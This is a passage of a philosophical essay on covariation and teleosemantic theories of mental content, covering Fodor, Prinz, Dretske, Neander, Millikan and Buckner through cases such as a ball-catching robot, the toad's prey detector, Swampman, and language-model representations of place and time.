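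Fodor's version, asymmetric dependence, is his reply to the disjunction problem. It says that a state S represents X only if the other causes of S depend on Xs causing S, and not the reverse. This condition compares laws, which can cover cases that never arise, so we can apply it to a world in which all bodies stay rigid. Suppose a state occurs at the sight of a moving ball. If soft bodies would trigger it only because rigid ones do, it represents a rigid body. But if soft bodies would look exactly the same, whatever stopped one kind from triggering the state would also stop the other. Neither law would then be more basic, so the state would represent neither kind of body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same result for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. On Fodor's conditions, a state that both minerals triggered could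 not have meant jadeite, nephrite or even jade.

Jesse Prinz's version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. According to *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga, 2012), Prinz holds that a kind of thing covaries with a concept if, other things being equal, it causes the concept in all nearby worlds where the person has that concept. The kind must also have been the first cause of the concept. This condition excludes look-alikes, such as a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition.

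One advantage of defining covariation across possible worlds is that a mental state can have content without a causal history. Philosophers imagine a creature called Swampman, which forms when lightning strikes a swamp and happens to be physically identical to a human being. Its brain states were not caused in the ordinary way, but they would respond to dogs and trees just as ours do. Artiga points out that Prinz loses this advantage by requiring concepts to have a first cause, because Swampman's concepts have none.

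Prinz's wording concerns what a thing causes in the worlds where it is present. A permanent condition is probably present in all nearby worlds, so to apply the wording to permanent conditions, we must also ask whether the state would differ in a world where the condition is absent or different.

Artiga also charges Prinz with circularity, an objection Fodor faces too, since monarch butterflies presumably cause someone's monarch concept in nearby worlds because the concept already means *monarch*. The objection has some force for human concepts but little for the thermometer, which responds to 22 °C because its mercury expands.

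### Which possible worlds are near?

Nearby worlds may differ from ours in ways that affect a concept's content. In one of Artiga's examples, an extremely unlikely childhood accident damages John's sight so that he cannot tell oranges from tangerines. He applies one concept to both, though an orange happened to trigger it first. In the nearest worlds, the accident never happened and only oranges trigger the concept. Prinz's criterion therefore implies that John's actual concept means *orange*, but it seems to mean *orange or tangerine*.

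Prinz could reply that the uninjured John has a different concept, but he cannot appeal to a difference in content to show this, because content is what he is trying to explain. The two concepts may also play the same role in John's thinking. Artiga supposes that the uninjured John, too, sometimes mistakes a tangerine for an orange, so he is disposed to apply his concept to both fruits.

With gravity, it is hard to decide how large a change to consider. The acceleration of a falling object at the Earth's surface ranges from about 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator to 9.83 at the poles. A world in which a ball-catcher lives at another latitude is very near, but a difference of half a percent may be too small to affect her brain. A world with the Moon's gravity would provide a clearer test but would differ in many other ways. A planet with such weak gravity, at our distance from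 the Sun, would probably have lost its air, so people could not live there.

### A controller trained under constant gravity

Engineers can avoid this last difficulty in a simulator, where they can change gravity without changing anything else. A simulated robot might learn to catch balls that roll off a ledge. Without air resistance, a ball that leaves a ledge of height h at speed v falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands v√(2h/g) metres away. The robot's controller contains a weight k, and training under a constant g of 9.8 adjusts it to √(2/9.8) = 0.452.

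The controller also has two activations, which change from trial to trial. Activation A is the predicted fall time, k√h. The controller calculates that the ball should have fallen a distance of t²/k² after t seconds, and activation E is the difference between that distance and the distance measured by the camera.

We can then change gravity to 1.6, roughly the Moon's, either only when we test the trained controller or from the start of training. The table gives the results for a ball that rolls off a 5-metre ledge at 2 metres per second.

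| | k | A (seconds) | E after half a second (metres) | Robot waits at | Ball lands at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at 9.8 | 0.452 | 1.01 | 0 | 2.02 m | 2.02 m |
| Trained at 9.8, tested at 1.6 | 0.452 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 2.02 m | 5.00 m |
| Trained and tested at 1.6 | 1.118 | 2.50 | 0 | 5.00 m | 5.00 m |

When gravity changes at test time, only E responds. After half a second it equals (9.8 − g)/8, so an observer could calculate gravity from it. By the counterfactual criterion, E represents gravity, or at least its departure from the usual value, and k does not. Retraining the robot under each gravity reverses this result. The weight k then takes a different value for each gravity, and an observer could recover g as 2/k², while E is zero whenever the robot works in the gravity it trained under. Activation A also changes, but it carries less information about gravity, because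 a predicted fall time of 2.5 seconds fits both a 5-metre ledge under the Moon's gravity and a 31-metre ledge under the Earth's.

The criterion does not specify which of the two changes to make. It is reasonable to change the conditions that prevailed when the state took its value. Training fixed the value of k, so we should ask what k would have been after different training. E takes a new value at each moment, so we should ask what it would be if gravity were different now. Both k and E then meet the criterion, but under different changes.

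Passing the counterfactual criterion still doesn't show that k represents gravity. If the camera made every distance look twice as long, k would be 0.319 after retraining, the same as if gravity had doubled. The weight therefore tracks gravity in the camera's units, and we can say it represents gravity only if we treat the camera's magnification as a channel condition. E is no more specific at test time, since an upward gust of wind or a camera fault could change it in the same way.

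In a real network it may also be hard to say which weight is k. Even under the same gravity, two training runs with different random starting weights can store the same adjustment in different places. An engineer can reduce the problem by using the same starting weights for both gravities. Otherwise she has to match the weights by what they do, which raises the same question as matching John's concept across possible worlds.

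Angela Mendelovici raises an objection that also involves gravity, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a person has a state that means *intrinsically heavy*, although no object is heavy independently of gravity. The same objects trigger the state every time on Earth, and the person mistakenly infers that they would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici argues that a theory of content has to allow for such reliable misrepresentation, since the content explains the mistake. But a covariation theory seems to have to assign the state a property that objects really have. If the effort of lifting triggers the state, it would vary with weight when gravity changed, so the theory would say that it represents weight and is correct on Earth. A covariation theorist can accept this and reply that the mistake lies in a further belief that weight is the same everywhere.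 Lifting experiments alone could not show which description is right.

### Tracking a change and breaking down

Without oxygen, a person would have no thoughts. The simplest form of the counterfactual criterion therefore implies that every thought she has, even one about a dog, represents oxygen.

Rupert discusses a similar case, the heart, which contributes to all of a person's mental states. He replies that the heart causes so many different states that it is not the most efficient cause of any particular one. The same reply excludes oxygen, but it would also exclude gravity if a brain's knowledge of gravity affected a great many of its states.

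A better requirement is that different values of the condition go with different values of the state, over some range. The working thermometer meets it between 20 °C and 22 °C, though not at a temperature that would melt the glass. The weight k meets it because k settles at a different value for each value of gravity used in training. Brain states don't meet it for oxygen, because removing oxygen stops them all, whether they concern dogs or trees.

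This requirement is still too weak to pick out representations. The distance by which the robot misses the ball also varies smoothly with gravity at test time. It is about 3 metres under the Moon's gravity and would be smaller under Mars's. Nobody would say that this distance represents gravity, and nothing in the robot uses that distance.

### Varying a future condition

The counterfactual criterion seems to let us connect a forecast with a future event by asking what the forecast would have been if the event had not happened. For the barometer, the answer depended on whether we imagine that the pressure never fell or that it fell and the wind then changed.

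The standard way to choose comes from David Lewis, who argued in 1979 that when we imagine a different event, we normally keep the past as it was until shortly before that event and then allow a small departure from what actually happened. In the nearest world without the storm, the wind changes after the barometer has read low, so the barometer's low reading fails the test, as does every other forecast made well before the event.

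In a *backtracking* counterfactual, we instead change the past to fit the imagined event, so that without the storm the pressure would never have fallen. Lewis accepted that people sometimes reason like this. In an example he took from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so one can also argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought that we ordinarily reason in the first way and backtrack only in special contexts.

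If we allow backtracking counterfactuals, forecasts can meet the counterfactual criterion, but meeting it adds little to ordinary covariation. With the probabilities used earlier for the barometer, the reading is high on 87% of days without a storm, which is our main reason for thinking it would have been high if no storm had come. The reading still covaries more closely with the pressure, so we have no reason to say that it represents the storm rather than the pressure that precedes it.

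The counterfactual criterion gives a less clear result for very short intervals. A rat cannot be somewhere else 120 milliseconds from now unless it first begins to move differently, so the nearest world in which it ends up elsewhere may already differ from ours when a place cell fires. Whether the firing depends on the future position would then be decided by how gradual a departure Lewis's rule allows, and it would be strange if the cell's content depended on that.

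Another option is to change the general pattern of low pressure bringing storms, rather than tomorrow's weather. If low pressure had never brought storms, animals would not have evolved a state that sends them to their burrows when the pressure falls. This counterfactual involves no backtracking, because the storms it removes came before the state evolved. It corresponds to retraining the robot under a different gravity, and it connects the state with storms in general, even when tonight's storm turns away.

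### Does vision represent the assumption that light comes from above?

A picture of a grey disc that is brighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is brighter at the bottom looks like a dent. Turning the page upside down swaps the two. The picture alone does not determine the shape, since a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same shading, but human vision behaves as if the light came from above.

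Light does not always come from above, so overhead light is not strictly a permanent condition. The internal assumption that light comes from above, however, operates in the same way at noon and by a campfire. Because mutual information is zero if either variable is constant, this assumption carries no information about where the light is now.

Bayesian theorists of perception treat the assumption as a *prior*, a probability that the visual system assigns before it takes the image into account. If bumps and dents are equally common, and each would produce the shading equally well under the right lighting, then

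P(bump | brighter at the top) = P(light from above).

If the prior probability of light from above is 0.9, the disc has a 0.9 probability of being a bump, whereas a prior of 0.5 would make the two shapes equally likely. On a literal reading of these models, something in the brain represents the 0.9.

Nico Orlandi rejects this reading in *The Innocent Eye* (2014). On Orlandi's view, the visual system is wired so that one pattern of shading leads us to see a bump and the opposite pattern leads us to see a dent. We have this wiring, and it works, because the light in our surroundings usually comes from above. We do not need to suppose that the system also represents the lighting and infers the shape from that representation.

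Experiments that change the lighting provide some evidence. Wayne Hershberger (1970) raised chickens in cages lit from below and found that they still responded to shading as if the light came from above. Their assumption about lighting did not depend on the conditions they were raised in, though it may well have depended on those their ancestors lived in. People seem more flexible. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) let participants touch the shapes they saw, which were arranged as if the light came from a different direction. The participants' judgements of shape shifted accordingly, and the shift carried over to a task in which they judged how light or dark surfaces were.

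Michael Rescorla, who defends a realist reading of the Bayesian models, cites this flexibility in their favour. The transfer between tasks is stronger evidence, because training on one task would not be expected to affect the other if the two relied on separate wiring. The experiment therefore suggests that both tasks rely on a common element that varies with experience. Orlandi can still answer that this element is adjustable wiring. To refute that, a Bayesian would have to say what more adjustable wiring needs in order to be a representation.

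Daniel Dennett's account from the early 1980s falls between Orlandi's position and the Bayesians'. He distinguishes three kinds of representation. A system represents a content explicitly if it stores a separate item with that content, implicitly if the content follows logically from what it stores explicitly, and *tacitly* if the content belongs to the way the whole system works. A pocket calculator can add correctly without storing any statement about addition, because the know-how is built into its circuits. Vision could likewise tacitly represent that light comes from above. If it does, Orlandi may be right that no separate item has that content, and the Bayesians are still right to attribute the content to the system.

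The notion of tacit representation may include too much. A fish's streamlined body suits the resistance of water and would have evolved differently in a thinner or thicker liquid. The fish's shape therefore passes a counterfactual test based on retraining as well as any visual assumption does. But if the fish's body tacitly represents the resistance of water, tacit representation is little more than being well adapted.

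The case for representation is stronger for the catching robot than for the fish. The robot's weight k is a single quantity used to calculate both the fall time and the ball's expected position, and changing k alters both results in the way a different gravity would require. A network that spread the same adjustment over thousands of weights, none of which had this effect by itself, might catch just as many balls, but its knowledge of gravity would be closer to what Dennett calls tacit knowledge.

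## What function and use add to covariation

In the simulated robot, both the weight k and the distance by which the robot misses the ball vary with gravity, but only k has a function in catching balls. Many philosophers think a representation differs from a mere correlate in having a function. According to *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. On some of these theories, a state represents the condition it has the function of covarying with, and on others, it represents the condition under which using the state succeeds.

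### Functions and errors

Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so the heart's function is to pump. Most teleosemantic theorists rely on an *etiological* theory of function, in which an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that led evolution or learning to preserve the type. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state whose function is to occur when a dog is present may occur when only a fox is present, and that is an error.

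The standard test case is the toad's prey detector. The T5(2) cells respond best to long, worm-like objects and, Collier reports, to small moving squares with sides up to 43% of the width of the toad's snout. The cells send signals straight to the motor system, which can make the toad turn, approach or snap. They also fire at a distasteful red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, and the toad tries to catch it. The firing is a mistake if the cells represent prey, but not if they represent a worm-like shape. Both candidates are properties of the same object, so the case doesn't test which link in the causal chain the cells represent.

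When a bell rings, it triggers a state in a dog's brain that makes the dog salivate before food arrives. This state tests how the theories handle future conditions. A setting like k in the brain of a person who catches balls tests how they handle permanent ones. A theory should also explain why the toad's cells do not represent gravity, even though gravity has been present every time a toad caught something.

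### Recruitment by learning

In 1988, Dretske tried to explain how a state acquires the function of indicating something. Suppose small, dark, moving specks activate a state N in a young bird, and most of these specks are flies. When the bird pecks while N is active, it usually gets food, and the reward strengthens the connection between N and pecking. Learning has recruited N to control pecking because N indicated flies, so N now has the function of indicating flies. Dretske called the speck that activates N on a particular occasion the *triggering cause* of the peck. The *structuring cause* is the earlier fact that N indicated flies, which explains why N produces pecking.

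Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. If N indicates flies only when the probability of a fly given N is 1, then the bird must never confuse flies with anything else while it is learning. But real animals make mistakes as they learn, and some keep learning all their lives. If a weaker correlation is enough, then during learning N indicates *housefly*, *fly*, *prey* and *small, dark, moving speck* to different degrees, and all of these correlations are connected with the reward.

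A toad that had learned to snap would raise the same problem. If toads inherit their detector, the theory helps even less, since Dretske continued to think that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour. The dog's state fits the theory better, because learning recruited it and the coming food need not cause it. But the state prepared the dog for food by tracking the bell, and the theory doesn't determine whether it represents the bell or the food.

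Dretske's later definition of indication, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, drops the requirement that the condition be uncertain beforehand, so every state indicates gravity. Because all states indicate gravity equally, this cannot explain why learning recruited one state rather than another, and no state acquires the function of indicating gravity. The theory therefore excludes gravity from the content of the toad's cells, but also from the content of k.

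### Response functions

On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what it has the function of responding to, and responding to something means being caused by it to do something else. The toad's T5(2) cells would fire just as strongly at an inedible object with the right shape and movement, so edibility makes no difference to them. Evolution cannot have favoured a sensitivity to edibility that no toad had. The theory therefore implies that the cells represent the worm-like shape.

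Neander thinks this content also suits the science of vision. Signals from the retina excite the T5(2) cells by one route and inhibit them by another, and the balance between the two makes the cells respond most strongly to worm-like shapes. Edibility plays no part in that explanation. On this theory, a toad that snaps at a red earthworm has made no perceptual error, but a frog with a damaged thalamus makes one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Shea objects that misrepresentation can also occur when every internal part works as it should, if the surroundings differ from those in which the behaviour evolved.

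On Neander's theory, the dog's state can represent only the bell, because food that has not arrived cannot cause that state. Tomorrow does not cause thoughts about tomorrow either. Neither case refutes the theory, because Neander offers it only for perception.

The ball-catcher's setting is harder to classify. If she acquires it by practice, her brain is sensitive to gravity, since practising on the Moon would have produced a different setting. But Neander requires evolution to have favoured this sensitivity, and because gravity is constant, a setting fixed at birth would have worked as well. The ability to adjust may have evolved because limbs grow, in which case its function is to respond to growth.

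### Conditions for success

Ruth Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses a state, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The function of diving is to escape danger, and past dives achieved this in the usual way only when there was danger nearby at the time of the splash. The splash therefore represents danger nearby at that time. As on Collier's theory, many of the alarms can be false.

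For the toad, this procedure selects prey. The prey-catching mechanism's function is to feed the toad, and it fed past toads when the cells fired in the presence of something edible. A worm-like shape without food in it never fed a toad, so snapping at the red earthworm is an error.

The procedure also selects the coming food as the content of the dog's state. Salivating is useful if food arrives soon, whether or not the bell rang, and wasteful otherwise. The bell therefore plays no part in the state's success condition, even if it carries more information about the state than the food does. So a success condition can select a future event over its precursor, which a comparison of correlations could not do.

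If the ball-catcher uses k as the robot does and nothing else goes wrong, the robot's formulas imply that her timing is right when g = 2/k². With k set to 0.452, she succeeds if g is 9.8. This condition does not require gravity ever to have varied.

A record of past successes is not enough to choose the right rule. If gravity was always 9.8 and the catcher's setting k was always 0.452, the rule g = 21.7k fits the record equally well. But for a setting of 1.118, that rule gives a gravity of about 24, while the catcher would succeed at 1.6. We must therefore also consider how she would use settings that she has never had.

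Success conditions can also include too much. Toads have always needed oxygen and gravity to catch prey, yet their T5(2) cells represent neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply on Millikan's behalf that admits only conditions specific to the state, meaning conditions that are not required, and do not normally hold, when the state is absent. This excludes gravity from the content of the toad's cells. But the restriction is a covariation requirement, because the condition must normally be absent when the state is absent, so it also excludes gravity from the content of k.

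A different restriction would separate the two cases. Millikan holds that representations belong to sets whose members correspond to different conditions, as splashes at different places warn of danger at different places. A different value of k would need a different gravity to succeed, whereas a toad needs the same gravity whether it strikes to the left or to the right. So although gravity is constant in both cases, it is part of the success condition for k in a way that it is not for the toad's cells.

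David Papineau identifies a belief's truth condition with its success condition, which is roughly whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If I want food and a belief makes me go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The theory can cover beliefs about the future in the same way. The difficulty is that I also act on beliefs about where the fridge is and what I can lift, so my success depends on several beliefs together. Papineau proposes to work out the conditions for whole sets of beliefs and then compare sets that share a belief. Even then, my success still depends on gravity and oxygen, which I may have no beliefs about.

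### Tracking the source of a correlation

Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory (2004) concerns cells in the cerebral cortex. As Buckner describes it, each cell learns to balance its inputs and outputs, and can do so by discovering features of the environment that vary together. Ryder takes this balancing to be the cell's function.

Suppose a simplified cell adjusts two groups of inputs until they agree as often as possible. Worms are present half the time. They look elongated 90% of the time and wriggle just as often, while other objects do each 10% of the time. If the two features are otherwise independent, signals of shape and wriggling agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated signals that are each on half the time. The cell will come to rely on shape and wriggling, which go together because worms produce both. On Ryder's approach, the cell represents their source, the worm.

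The toad's T5(2) cells are not cortical, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. A cortical cell with similar inputs would represent a kind of animal rather than its shape or edibility. It is less clear how broad that kind would be, since slugs and millipedes might produce the same pair of signals. In the dog's case, the correlated signals are the bell and the later taste of food. The food did not cause the bell. The keeper provides both and is their common source, so if the source must be a cause, the state represents the keeper. With falling balls, greater heights go with longer falls because of gravity. Gravity is the same for every ball, while the height varies, so a cell that balances its inputs would track the height.

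Ryder bases a cell's function on its past balancing. Buckner objects that the signals the cell followed at the time could explain that balancing. If so, the cell might represent only a fixed cluster of appearances.

### Where error correction is heading

Buckner proposes that a state's content depends on how its correlations are likely to change. Animals get better at recognising things, so a state's past and present correlations may be a poor guide to what it represents. On his theory, a state represents whatever properly functioning error correction is likely to make it indicate better in the animal's environment, if it changes the state at all. The theory is forward-looking because these revisions lie in the future, but the content itself can be something present, such as a cat.

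Buckner's main example is a model of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers. A network receives a pattern of sensory signals, predicts the next pattern, compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. Its middle layer has too few units to store every pattern separately, so it has to group patterns by what they predict. Buckner expects the groups to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals are mostly natural kinds.

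When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past discriminations do not show that calling the tiger a kitty was a mistake. But she was very likely to learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that her mental state already meant *cat*.

Experiments can test whether an animal's state is open to this sort of improvement. Ravens guard their hidden food when another raven is watching, but sceptics suggest that they respond only to the direction of its gaze and don't represent seeing. In an experiment that Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber published with Buckner in 2016, ravens first learned to spy through a peephole on a person hiding food, which they could then steal. Later, they hid food themselves near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they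 did when a raven watched through an open window. A fixed response to gaze does not explain this, because they could see no other bird. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, and the result is weaker evidence for what the ravens' state represented before the peephole training, since the training may have widened its content.

If a toad keeps snapping at inedible objects no matter how often it fails to get food, its cells have no content of Buckner's kind, though they may have a simpler kind. If bad meals gradually taught it to ignore red earthworms, the cells' content would be moving towards *prey*. Suppose that food follows the dog's bell 70% of the time, but 95% of the time when the bell is accompanied by the keeper's footsteps. Error correction should make the dog's internal state depend on the footsteps as well. The state will then indicate both the coming food and the keeper's arrival better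 than before, and the theory does not determine which of them it represents.

Practice moves the ball-catcher's setting, k, towards the value that suits gravity. This is promising, because k changes during learning even though gravity does not. But Buckner defines content by what a state comes to *indicate* better, and k cannot indicate gravity, because nothing can covary with a constant. He would have to say instead that k comes to *match* gravity better, which is close to giving k a success condition. Other states are unlikely to acquire gravity as their content. Buckner cites William James's observation that we could hardly tell coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. A network under pressure to use few representations is similarly unlikely to represent separately something that accompanies everything else.

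The appeal to likely revisions raises the question of which future counts. Two children with identical brains might both call cats and tigers "kitty", though one will grow up among pet cats and the other in a wildlife park that has only tigers. Their states may have different contents even now. Buckner accepts that the answer depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely in the child's environment. He adds that a state midway between *cat* and *tiger* might split in two, and that an unlikely series of revisions could change its content. He welcomes these as questions for further research, but they affect the definition itself. For example, if the second child's family has bought the park but not yet moved there, the definition doesn't determine whether her environment includes it.

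Another worry is that a system cannot detect an error unless its states already have content. Buckner replies with the example of a plastic duck that activates an animal's duck state. The animal then expects quacking and feathers, and it can detect the error when these do not appear. It does not need to know what its state will eventually indicate, so later revisions do not have to affect the present. Not every revision counts as correct, since a bad one produces more failed predictions and is unlikely to last.

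This answers the charge of direct circularity, but the account still depends on simpler contents. Buckner holds that the states for quacking and feathers get their content from evolution or basic conditioning, so any indeterminacy in those contents carries over to the contents built on them. His definition also refers to *properly functioning* error correction. This qualification prevents a brain injury that steadily distorts learning from determining what a state represents, but it requires an account of proper function, and the usual account is historical.

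| Theory | Toad's prey detector | Dog's state before food | Ball-catcher's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | If learned, prey or shape | Bell or food | Not gravity |
| Neander | Worm-like shape | Bell | Gravity only if evolution favoured responding to it |
| Millikan | Prey | Coming food | Gravity, if unused settings count |
| Ryder | For a similar cortical cell, a kind of animal | Keeper | Not gravity |
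| Buckner | Prey, if the toad can learn from its errors | Food or keeper's arrival | Gravity, if matching replaces indicating |

### Whether success conditions still involve covariation

Collier imagines toads that live surrounded by prey and flick their tongues at random. The flicks succeed because prey is always present, but we would not say that anything in these toads represents prey. So having a success condition is not enough for representation. Shea, like the philosopher Carolyn Price, requires such a state to carry correlational information as well.

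Millikan also relies on something like covariation when she replies to an objection about overly specific contents, because on her reply what the system can detect limits what the state can represent. An infected fly does not benefit a frog, nor does a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so her theory seems to imply that the frog represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. She answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a state only if it had access to signs of infection or crows, and it has no such access.

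We can combine the two requirements for the dog's state. It covaries with both the bell and the food, so both are candidates for its content, and the way the dog uses it makes the food its content. This is still a covariation theory in the weak sense that covariation supplies the candidates, but the strength of the covariation doesn't determine the content.

Gravity is not a candidate for what k represents under the combined rule, because k does not actually covary with it. If k does represent gravity, we need another reason to treat k differently from the random tongue-flicks. One good reason is that other values of k would succeed under other gravities. Another is that k took its present value because of the gravity in which the catcher practised. A covariation theorist can describe the second reason as covariation across counterfactual histories, but the content comes from how the catcher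 uses k.

A permanent condition can also be part of a success condition but not be worth including in the content. Every fly that fed a frog was within the frog's *light cone*, the region of space and time that could affect the frog or be affected by it. Shea excludes *fly within the light cone* because such properties do not normally appear in causal explanations. His argument does not exclude gravity, which does appear in explanations of falling balls.

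### Several explanations of one success

Suppose a new form of haemoglobin raises the oxygen uptake of antelopes. They can then climb higher, reach better pasture and have more young. Each step helps to explain why evolution favoured the new form, so "what evolution favoured it for" does not pick out a single effect. Similarly, detecting worm-like shapes led toads to catch prey, which fed the toads and helped them reproduce. Neander and Millikan each select one step in this sequence.

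The choice can make a large difference to what a state represents. In a story by Paul Pietroski, a mutation gives colour-blind animals called kimu a state that red things trigger. They like being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Evolution favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place free of snorf, and Neander's implies that it represents red. Pietroski points out that kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if a red flag were planted among them. Price replies that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Shea gives the intuition about red little weight, because we probably imagine kimu with conscious experiences of colour. In a much simpler creature, he would accept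 that the state represents the snorf-free direction.

Collier accepts both contents for the toad's cells on the basis of David Marr's distinction between explaining how a system processes its input and explaining what problem the processing solves. He compares having two contents to saying that some guests came to a party, which can convey both that at least one came and that not all did without making "some" indeterminate.

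One objection is that the cells might then represent the disjunction *prey or worm-like shape*. Collier replies that following prey and following the shape contributed separately to the toads' fitness. If all prey were brown, one type of toad could detect it by colour and another by shape. If both types caught the same amount, the type whose detector used fewer resources would do better. The two types would share the function of following prey but do it by different means.

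Human colour vision raises another objection to Collier's theory. If our ancestors evolved the ability to see red because it helped them find ripe fruit, the theory seems to imply that seeing red represents ripe fruit. Collier replies that the toad's cells lead directly to prey-catching, whereas our perception of red serves many purposes. Functions also change over time. Feathers, for example, first spread because they kept birds warm, but persisted because they enabled flight. It is therefore doubtful that red-detecting cells still have the function of finding fruit, though Collier admits that we can only speculate about their actual function.

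It is harder for Collier to explain why there should be only two contents. He excludes the light between the worm and the toad as a channel condition, arguing that no reasonable biologist would include it in a model of how the circuit evolved. But a biologist's interests do not determine what a toad represents. Other philosophers accept some indeterminacy. Shea, for example, sees no reason why a frog's simple visual system should distinguish a flying insect from a flying nutritious object.

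### Swampman and the need for a history

Theories that base function on history have trouble with Swampman, an accidental duplicate of Donald Davidson that Davidson imagined in 1987. Swampman's states would covary with dogs just as Davidson's do, but neither evolution nor learning has given them a function, so on the standard teleosemantic theories they represent nothing. So on these theories he could make witty remarks to his friends without having any thoughts. If Swampman is conscious, the result is stranger still, because having a sensation of red seems to involve its seeming to him that something is red, and that seeming already has content.

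Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be wrong. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but on a widely accepted view such water is impossible. Content may likewise have a hidden, historical nature. Neander adds that we are used to seeing complex organs that evolved, so we attribute functions to Swampman's eyes out of habit. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts but says that teleosemantics describes only what content is in the actual world. Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of reducing content to function, since there could then be content without the function.

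Another reply drops the historical account of function. Bence Nanay holds roughly that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states could have functions of this kind from the start, though critics have attacked the theory. Shea keeps the appeal to history but counts contributions to an individual's own survival, so Swampman's states would have no functions at first but could acquire them once they had helped keep him alive.

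Buckner's theory may not fully avoid the Swampman problem. Swampman and Davidson would learn from their errors in the same way, but the duck state depends on simpler states for quacking and feathers. If those simpler states get their content from evolution and conditioning, Swampman's have no content.

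## Distal and permanent conditions in trained networks

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Cities, dogs and board games can affect its activations only through text, so it is an unusually pure case of the distality problem. It is also easier to study than a toad, because researchers can read every activation exactly and train a second network under different conditions.

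### Text between the network and the world

Let T be the input text, W a condition in the world and S the state of a feature, on or off. Once training has fixed the weights, the text alone determines S:

P(S | T and W) = P(S | T),

and this probability is always 0 or 1. The text therefore screens off the world from the feature, and by the data processing inequality I(S; W) ≤ I(S; T). Since no uncertainty about S remains once we know the text, I(S; T) equals H(S), the most information that S can carry about anything.

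A feature that is on for half of all inputs carries 1 bit of information about whether the text belongs to the class that turns it on. If 90% of the texts in that class and 10% of the others name a coastal town, the feature carries only 0.53 bits about whether the town is on the coast. A rule that selects the strongest covariation will always select some property of the text.

Towns also differ from the dog in the park, which comes and goes, because a town's distance from the sea stays the same while the model runs. Only the name in the input varies. If the sea reached an inland town tomorrow, the activations for the town's name would not change. The town's location could only have affected the network earlier, by influencing what people wrote about the town and, through that text, the weights. Many distal conditions are therefore also permanent for a language model.

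### Maps and calendars in word statistics

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), the best-known study of place and time in language models, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from activations on their names. Earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates from word statistics alone, but only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reviews similar findings. Language models predicted coordinates and shared borders better than chance, and GPT-3's colour terms had nearly the same arrangement as the colours themselves.

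*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a more modest explanation of these results. It reports that static word embeddings also predict coordinates and years of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. A static embedding assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to occur near it, and does not process the sentence. The language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. But where the study could examine this advantage, it came mostly from placing towns in the right country or people in the right century. A map or timeline would also help to order the towns within a country and the people within a century.

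Much of the remaining advantage came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Static vectors for separate Wikipedia entities, which distinguish Paris in Texas from Paris in France, matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word statistics produce map-like arrangements. Words for times co-occur at a rate that depends mainly on how far apart the times are, and words for places at a rate that depends mainly on distance. Take the months, numbered from 0 to 11, and let C be a table of how often each pair co-occurs. Suppose each entry depends only on how many months apart the two are around the year. If we multiply C by the list of numbers cos(30° × i), where i is the month, the result is the same list multiplied by a constant. The same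 holds for sin(30° × i). Training a word embedding roughly amounts to keeping the few lists that C stretches most. If it keeps these two, month i has the coordinates

(cos(30° × i), sin(30° × i)),

and the twelve months form a circle. The paper proves its results for word embeddings and finds similar geometry in larger models, including curved lines for historical time and curved sheets for maps.

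On this explanation, the calendar shapes the circle only through the table C. It doesn't follow that the activations represent word statistics and not times or places, because a state can depend on something only through text and still be about that thing. A child who learns geography from a misprinted atlas, for example, acquires a false belief about a town, not a true belief about the atlas, even though the town affects the belief only through the atlas. The 2026 results do show that word statistics are enough for much of the success on these probing tasks, so that success is weak evidence of a map.

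### One subject in several languages and in pictures

Dretske and Schulte appealed to states that respond to one object through many different stimuli. Some learned features seem to behave like this. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their own findings with earlier "region" neurons in models trained on both images and text.

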